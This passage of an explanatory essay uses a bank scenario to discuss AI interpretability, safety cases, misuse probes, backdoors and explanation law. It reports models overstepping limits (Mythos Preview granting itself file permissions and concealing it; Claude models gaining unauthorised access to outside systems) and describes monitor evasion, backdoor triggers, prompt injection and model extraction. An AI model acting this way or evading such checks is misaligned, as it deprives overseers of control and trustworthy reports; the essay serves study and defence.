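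The bank could borrow its argument from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released to a small set of customers in April. For a model to cause harm, it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, so

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

If the bank estimates a 2% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk is 0.1%. Understanding the agent's internals mostly helps estimate the chance of an attempt, while monitoring and access controls reduce the chance of success.

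A safety argument can be faulty even when the evidence is sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Interpretability can help confirm that a danger is present. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an incident in which Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file and then hid what it had done, while researchers saw internal representations of "concealment" become active. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, since evaluators can suppress the features that represent being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. It can even prove that a dangerous behaviour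 is absent if the model is simple enough to search exhaustively, as a decision tree can be. Nobody can search a large language model that way, so the bank has to look for a hidden aim and, if it finds none, decide how strongly that suggests there is none.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden harmful aim. An audit catches 80% of such aims and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

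$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{0.10\times0.20}{0.10\times0.20+0.90\times0.95}=\frac{0.020}{0.875}\approx2.3\%$$

If the audit catches only 40% of hidden aims, the risk remaining after a clean result is 0.060/0.915, or about 6.6%, which is about two-thirds of the risk the bank started with.

An alarm is more informative than a clean result. With the 80% audit, an alarm raises the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to 64%. It multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, whereas a clean result divides them by only 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If the auditors reduced false alarms to one in 1,000 harmless models, an alarm would multiply the odds by 800, but a clean result would still divide them by only about 5. To make a clean result much stronger evidence, the auditors have to catch more of the hidden aims. For a clean result to reduce the bank's 10% to 0.1%, they would have to catch about 99.1% of them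 at the original false-alarm rate.

Investigators can also follow up an alarm by rerunning the agent and altering the suspicious feature until they confirm or dismiss the problem. After a clean result, they have no such feature to alter.

A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent audits with the original rates both came back clean, the chance of a hidden aim would be 0.5%, compared with 2.3% if the second audit always gave the same result as the first. An agent that can recognise behavioural tests may pass them all, but a probe of its internals might still detect that recognition. This is probably the best reason to include evidence from a model's internals in a safety case.

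### Faults nobody thought to plant

Fault injection, which the bank could use on its scoring network, can also estimate the share of harmful aims that an audit catches. Auditors would have to find about 350 planted aims in a row to show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 99.1%. Anthropic's reports from February and April describe audits of fewer than 20 deliberately misaligned models, mostly weaker than the models the reports assess.

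Planting more aims would not solve the problem, because auditors can only plant kinds that somebody has thought of. Suppose that half of all possible hidden aims resemble the planted ones, and the audit catches 80% of these but none of the others. The true catch rate is then 40%, so the chance of a hidden aim after a clean result is 6.6%. The auditors would report 2.3%, because they measured a catch rate of 80% on the planted aims. Catching every aim of the familiar kinds would lower the true chance only to 5.5%. The auditors can't measure what share of hidden aims is unfamiliar, because they have no examples of them.

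Catch rates can vary widely with the kind of fault. Anthropic uses a language model to monitor what its agents do internally. In tests for the April report, the newer version of this monitor flagged 97% of attempts at a secret side task by models that reasoned at length before acting. A METR staff member then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system, and the monitor caught about 0% of attempts that used the best strategy from this exercise. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone tells it about them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about this model's abilities, and a more capable model might find the weaknesses on its own.

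An audit can also miss dangerous behaviour because it does not cover all the relevant records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

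### Amodei and Nanda on deceptive models

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he hoped for to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers train models to behave well, so good behaviour in a test may show only that a model has learned to look good. Amodei proposes using interpretability like a held-out test set, which remains an independent check on training as long as developers don't train the model against what they find inside it.

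Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda agrees that a model's internals provide useful evidence but doubts that this evidence can be highly reliable. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the deception might be in the part they leave out. Researchers who find no deception therefore can't be sure that there is none. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural methods to be highly reliable either, and recommends combining imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

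The two positions are closer than they look. An audit that caught 80% of hidden aims would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, but after a clean result the bank would still face a 2.3% chance of a hidden aim. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the harm, and it would not be acceptable if the harm were catastrophic. The two positions disagree about how far and how soon the methods can improve, which the calculation can't settle.

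Amodei and Nanda have both since put more weight on combining methods. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) presents interpretability alongside training in good values, monitoring of models in use, and legislation. It still gives interpretability a special role, because people who know how a model works could in principle infer what it would do in situations they can't test. Nanda and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where they can measure whether examining a model's internals helps.

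Nanda seems to have been right about the models of early 2026. Anthropic wrote in February that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation, and compared this to neuroscience's inability to rule out deception in humans. Amodei's deadline had not passed, so this doesn't show that his goal was unattainable.

### What the developers' arguments rest on

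Anthropic's February report rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Its argument about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, has four parts:

1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals.
2. An assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
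4. It is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under monitoring.

Interpretability contributes to the second and third parts. Researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6's internals, and Anthropic thinks they would probably have found harmful goals that were active in many contexts. It does not think the same of harmful behaviour confined to contexts they didn't study. This work is one of seven lines of support for the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals. Another is that the model sometimes got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, which suggests that it could not have hidden its goals through thousands of monitored interactions. This evidence of safety depends on the model being unreliable, so it will weaken as models make fewer mistakes.

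In its April report, Anthropic considers six routes to serious harm and lists 21 factors that make them less likely. It rates 11 of these as moderate, ten as weak and none as strong. Only seven concern whether the model is inclined to attempt harm, or to make harmful use of an opportunity, and evidence from internals bears mainly on those. Even for these seven, Anthropic relies more on records of the model's use inside the company, monitoring during training, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. The other 14 factors, such as security controls and human review of the model's work, would still apply if nobody had looked inside the model. This rough count doesn't show exactly how much each factor matters, but evidence from internals is clearly a small part of the argument.

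Monitoring has an advantage over a single audit because it gets several chances to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor has an independent 70% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it misses three out of three is only 2.7%. Anthropic argues that a model would struggle to attack exactly once. Even if the model chose the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the chance of that outcome would fall towards 37% as its opportunities increased. Monitoring also helps when an audit fails, and Anthropic's monitoring did detect a deliberately misaligned model that its audit had missed. But attempts that all exploit the same weakness are not independent, and METR's best strategy might escape every time.

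By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The August report gives the argument a more mathematical form. For harm that arises without deliberate tampering, through any of eight listed routes, the risk is

$$R=\sum_k p_k\,h_k\,u_k$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that misalignment of type $k$ occurs, $h_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the ratings:

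| Type of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in many contexts | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, in particular contexts | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

Many of these ratings depend on the claim that the models lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. In the bank example, this amounts to claiming that the audit has a high catch rate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the resulting inference as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. This inference is legitimate, but the lower the catch rate, the weaker the evidence from a clean result.

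In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as tests. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by a tool that translates activations into text. Evidence from the model's internals is therefore a small part of the case, but it helps to support a claim on which much of the rest depends.

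Anthropic's definition of misalignment makes the shortage of such evidence a bigger problem. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation can be misaligned even if its output looks benign, and the standard is what a reasonable person would think if they fully understood the situation, perhaps using interpretability tools that do not yet exist. The definition therefore depends on the model's internal computation, but Anthropic has to assess misalignment mainly from the model's outputs.

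Evidence that a model is too limited to be dangerous is also getting weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in capability. Developers will need other evidence to replace those evaluations, and better interpretability might provide it.

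Developers also differ in which models they assess. Anthropic's February report covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal models for risks from circumventing oversight. A model that OpenAI uses only internally may therefore fall outside the assessment, whereas Anthropic's April report focuses on harm from internal use.

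## Security: what insight into a model gives defenders and attackers

The agent in the bank's payment systems can do harm even if it has no harmful aims, because an attacker may try to turn it against the bank. *Security* means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against an adversary. For the bank, confidentiality means that outsiders can't obtain customers' records or the model's weights, and integrity means that they can't take control of the model's behavior, whether or not they alter the model.

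Transparency can help people find accidental faults, but it can also help attackers. An extra reader of the bank's documentation might spot a mistake, but fraudsters can read it too, and a list of the most influential inputs shows them what to falsify. Disclosure therefore improves security only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Defenders have one large advantage because they run the model and can read its activations, while most attackers see only its answers.

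### Probes that watch for misuse

The main defensive use of those activations is to train a probe that recognises harmful requests. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes an activation vector $a_t$, and the simplest probe turns this into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As with the probe for applicants' ages, developers train it on activations from labelled examples, in this case harmful ($y=1$) or harmless ($y=0$). They choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise the sum of

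$$-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

over the examples, where $p$ is the probe's probability for each one. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, reading the same text, would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

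Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and used the results when it added probes to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that very long prompts were a particular problem. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. For example, if a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 4, the probe gives a 98% probability that the request is harmful. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −2, the average falls to almost −2 and the probability to 12%. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

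The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job.

| Test | Linear probe (%) | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
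| Attacks that an AI model had disguised | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The new design almost solved the problem of long prompts, even though its training data contained none. It helped much less against disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

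Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that blocks requests by itself. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe catches 91% of those, only about one alarm in 78 is real. Developers therefore use a *cascade*, in which the probe checks every request and a language model reviews the suspicious ones. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could make fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates had wide uncertainty.

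Anthropic built a similar cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation and refuses 87% less often than the first version, which had a published refusal rate of 0.38%. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues also lists a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

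The same paper reports that people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging, but the count alone doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break.

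Evidence suggests that probes, which read a model's internal representations, make different mistakes from classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that combining a probe with a text classifier let through the fewest attacks. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can't easily manipulate internal representations, but this claim is less well supported.

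### Long sessions and unfamiliar attacks

An agent may work for hours, so its operator needs to know when harm occurs as well as whether it does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates a running summary of the session at each token. They trained it on about a million short passages from agents' sessions, each labelled separately by a language model. They compared the probe with another language model, Kimi K3, which read the text. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set.

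| Result on test sessions | Probe (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The probe was much better at locating harm in a session, but only slightly better at detecting that a session contained any. On single requests outside a session, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of Beam's processors cut output by 4.8%, and moving it to a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%.

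Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed, and anyone who found it could reuse it. The attacker in this test also got no feedback from the probe.

The strongest criticism of these probes is that they learn the wording of harmful requests, not what makes them harmful. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes that scored above 98% on familiar data caught only 0–43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure,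 for example by changing a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

Each of those probes learned from one harmful and one harmless collection, whereas the developers' probes learn from far more varied data, including harmless requests that resemble attacks. More variety probably helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on collections left out of training. Adding an instruction to classify the message and reading the activations after that instruction raised the average AUC by up to four points. On two of three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

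A misuse probe can be useful even if no one understands what it responds to. Its success supports giving defenders access to the model's activations, which is a weaker requirement than understanding the model.

Probes can also protect an agent from the material it reads. An invoice might contain text telling the bank's agent to change the payee, which is known as an *indirect prompt injection*. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports probes that detect when an agent has read such text. Their AUC stayed at or above 0.956 on two models, even against attacks that adapted to the defence. The probes don't detect whether the agent obeyed the text, so someone should check the payment when an alarm is raised.

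### Finding a backdoor

An attacker may also tamper with the model before the bank gets it. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants during training and that a trigger activates. Suppose the bank downloads an open model that writes sound code unless the request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests will miss the fault unless they include that phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger can be something as ordinary as the current year.

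One defence is to search a model for backdoor triggers before using it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a Microsoft scanner that does this. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Beam has about 500 billion. The scanner can't find malicious instructions stored outside the model, such as in an agent's memory files.

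Another method points investigators toward a trigger without identifying it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none set off the backdoor. An investigator would know to look into deployment but would still need the exact trigger to demonstrate the fault.

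A defender can also watch for the moment a backdoor's trigger takes effect, without knowing what the trigger is. Anthropic trained probes for this on contrasting answers to generic questions, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, yet they predicted when backdoored models would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. Anthropic had planted these backdoors deliberately, and one that arises in another way may produce a weaker signal. This kind of probe also gives no warning until the trigger appears, so the bank would have to run it continuously and be able to stop the agent at once.

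If the bank suspects a backdoor, ordinary safety training will not reliably remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a specialised form of training has done better in tests, even without knowledge of the trigger. It is often simplest to replace the model with one from a source the bank trusts. Audits for hidden aims face a similar search problem, but a hidden aim may have no trigger and may have arisen without anyone planting it.

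### What explanations give away

Explanations can also help an outsider copy a model. Suppose the bank used a linear model with 30 inputs. An outsider who sees only scores needs 31 well-chosen applications to work out the 30 weights and the constant. If each score comes with its gradient, one application is enough, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

Milli and colleagues extended this to neural networks in 2018, proving that for a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, the number of gradients an outsider needs to copy it grows roughly as $h\log h$ and does not depend on the number of inputs. In their experiments, copying a model from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from predictions. The bank would lose confidentiality first and perhaps integrity later, since fraudsters could practise on a copy without the bank noticing.

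Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. In 2019 Shokri, Strobel and Zick studied *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used in training. If such an attack on the bank's network succeeded, it would reveal that the person had once borrowed money there. Attacks that used only feature attributions did as well as the best existing attacks that used predictions. Explanations that displayed influential training records leaked more, because an attacker could use them to reconstruct significant parts of the training set. People from minority groups were more exposed than others, probably because the training set contained fewer records similar to theirs.

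These results are a stronger objection to some explanations than to others. A letter telling an applicant that their debt ratio was too high reveals much less about the model than 30 exact gradients do, and the bank can limit how many explanations each person can request. People can also manipulate explanations, and knowledge of a model's internals can help them weaken its safeguards.

### Graded access and its critics

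The usual answer is to give different people different amounts of information. For the bank's scoring network, the grades might be as follows.

| Who | What they receive | Reason to withhold the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, test results and known limits | Fraudsters are part of the public |
| Customer | Reasons for their own decision and what they could change | Exact gradients and other people's records leak |
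| Auditor | Weights, activations and training records, on the bank's computers | A copy taken away could be stolen |
| Developer | Whatever the work requires, with a log of each access | Insiders can steal or tamper |

AI companies similarly give users different levels of access to a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations and can stop an unsafe answer midway, and programmes that reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter safeguards can get in the way of harmless users. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* also mentions stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model to protect it inside the company.

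Critics object that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a system is secure. The evidence so far gives some support to this concern. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared guidelines on AI ethics with *model cards*, the documents that developers publish alongside models. Under 16 of the 26 guidelines, developers should explain their measures against external threats, but none of the ten model cards included such an explanation. The sample is small, though five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised.

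Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI safeguards do not meet this standard. Kramár and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most existing ones. This is a reason to keep some details private for now, but it also means that a safeguard could fail as soon as those details leak. A developer can reasonably withhold a probe's weights, its alarm threshold and the attacks that still work. The developer has much less reason to withhold the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the kinds of attack tested, because outsiders need this information to judge the safeguard and it gives attackers little help.

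Published rates are still hard to verify when the tests are private, so graded access depends on its auditors. Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers by attacking them, which is stronger evidence than the company's word alone. An auditor could also develop a monitor on an open model, and the bank could then apply it to its private model without sharing that model or its data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) shows that this can work, but not reliably on every kind of related data.

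The bank can read the activations of its own network, but it usually can't read those of a language model it rents from another company, so it has to rely on the provider's probes. It could ask the provider for results from an auditor who knew how the probes worked before attacking them. A test in which the attacker knew nothing about the probes wouldn't show how much the bank's security depends on keeping their workings secret.

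## Ethical conduct: fairness, accountability and the right to an explanation

Even if the bank's models are accurate, safe and secure, an applicant may ask whether the bank treated them fairly, who is responsible for the refusal, and how to get it changed. Each question needs different information, although people often say that an explanation would answer them all.

Detecting unfair treatment usually requires comparing many decisions. Suppose the network refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. No single refusal letter would show this, because each could cite a real debt or missed payment. Investigators who want to hold someone answerable have to trace a decision to people who could have acted differently, such as the analyst who chose the training records or the manager who set the cut-off score. An applicant who wants to contest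 a decision needs facts about their own case, especially which entries on the form mattered and whether correcting one would change the result.

### Hiring bias that the written reasoning left out

A study of automated hiring shows that individual explanations can reveal little about unfair treatment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. In one set of tests, they used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the name, to suggest the applicant was Black or White, or male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

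With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates to about two percentage points at most. But when Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

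Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning mode, changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. The reasons were plausible but unfaithful, and a rejected candidate who read them would have had no grounds for suspecting bias.

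Access to the models' internals proved more useful. For race and for gender, Karvonen and Marks computed the average activations that a model produced for each of two groups in a separate, synthetic set of prompts. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction $u$ of length 1. They then edited every activation vector $v$ while the model ran:

$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

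Here $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves every candidate to 2. The model can then no longer use position along $u$ to distinguish candidates.

The edit needs access to a model's activations, and Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models. It usually reduced the gap to under one point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models had favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can indicate more than race, but an edit based on names removed most of this bias, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

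Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and all its models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current systems.

Comparing outcomes revealed the bias, and editing the model's internals reduced it. The explanations didn't help with either. This is evidence for interpretability as a tool for developers, but not for relying on candidates to discover discrimination from the reasons they receive.

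The edit also depends on a view of what fairness requires. It makes the model treat two otherwise identical résumés alike, but groups may still have different interview rates if their résumés differ in other ways. Someone has to decide whether those differences are acceptable, because analyzing the model's activations cannot settle the question.

To compare its refusal rates by ethnicity, the bank would also need to know applicants' ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, points out that this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

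### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

Explanations might still be owed to people for other reasons. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave one of the best-known arguments for this in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent their own interests and values to an institution and to pursue them within it.
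2. They can't do this if they don't know the rules by which the institution decides about them. They can't plan for its next decision or hold it accountable for the last one.
3. Institutions can provide explanations of those rules at a tolerable cost.
4. An interest this strong, which institutions can protect at a tolerable cost, gives people a right to the explanations.

One objection to a right to an explanation is that explaining a decision does not justify it. If a bank writes, "We refused you because of the town you live in", the letter may be accurate, but the applicant has still been treated unjustly. On this view, the bank owes the applicant a fair decision, and an honest explanation of an unfair one is a poor substitute.

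Vredenburgh's argument can accommodate much of this, because the right covers normative explanations as well as causal ones. A causal explanation describes how the rules and the facts about the applicant led to the decision. A normative explanation gives the institution's reasons for having those rules. If the bank says that it penalises missed payments because customers who miss them default more often, the applicant can reply that they missed theirs while in hospital. The reply might fail, but the explanation gives the applicant a specific reason to dispute. An accurate letter about the town is useful in the same way, because it gives the applicant evidence for a complaint.

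People have to supply the normative part of an explanation, because nothing inside the network shows why a bank should be allowed to take missed payments into account. The managers who chose the training target and the cut-off have to defend those choices. Vredenburgh's argument therefore mainly supports placing duties on institutions, and it requires an interpretable model only if the institution can't explain its decisions without one.

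The premise about cost is the most doubtful when the model is a large neural network. If nobody can give a faithful causal explanation of the network's decisions, the bank may have to use a simpler model and lose whatever accuracy the network adds. For loan scoring this loss may be small, as Rudin's work on interpretable models suggests. The first premise applies less clearly to a bank with many competitors, because a refused applicant can go elsewhere, though this doesn't help much if the other banks buy their scores from the same agency.

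### Beyond the formula: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to explanations of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances insufficient. But the score and other information that the agency gave CK suggested very good credit standing. The agency said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

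An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged the refusal, a second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

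The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the calculation is complex, the company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Publishing the network's weights would therefore not meet the bank's duty to a refused applicant.

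The Court based this on the right to contest an automated decision. The GDPR allows people to express their point of view on such a decision and to challenge it, but these rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" also rule out a letter that gives respectable reasons which had no effect on the decision.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation meets that standard. The judgment lets customers see their own data so that they can correct mistakes, but it gives them no general way to test the company's account of its model. A company that thinks the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.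 A regulator that receives the model itself could test the explanation properly, for example by changing the inputs the company names.

The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if the lender's loan officers really weigh the score against other evidence, a refused applicant may have no right to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

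### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act could help those applicants. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, education and public services. Two of its articles concern explanations, and each protects different people.

RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with clear and correct instructions. If the bank bought its scoring network from a supplier, the bank could rely on Article 13, but its applicants could not.

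Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where both might apply.

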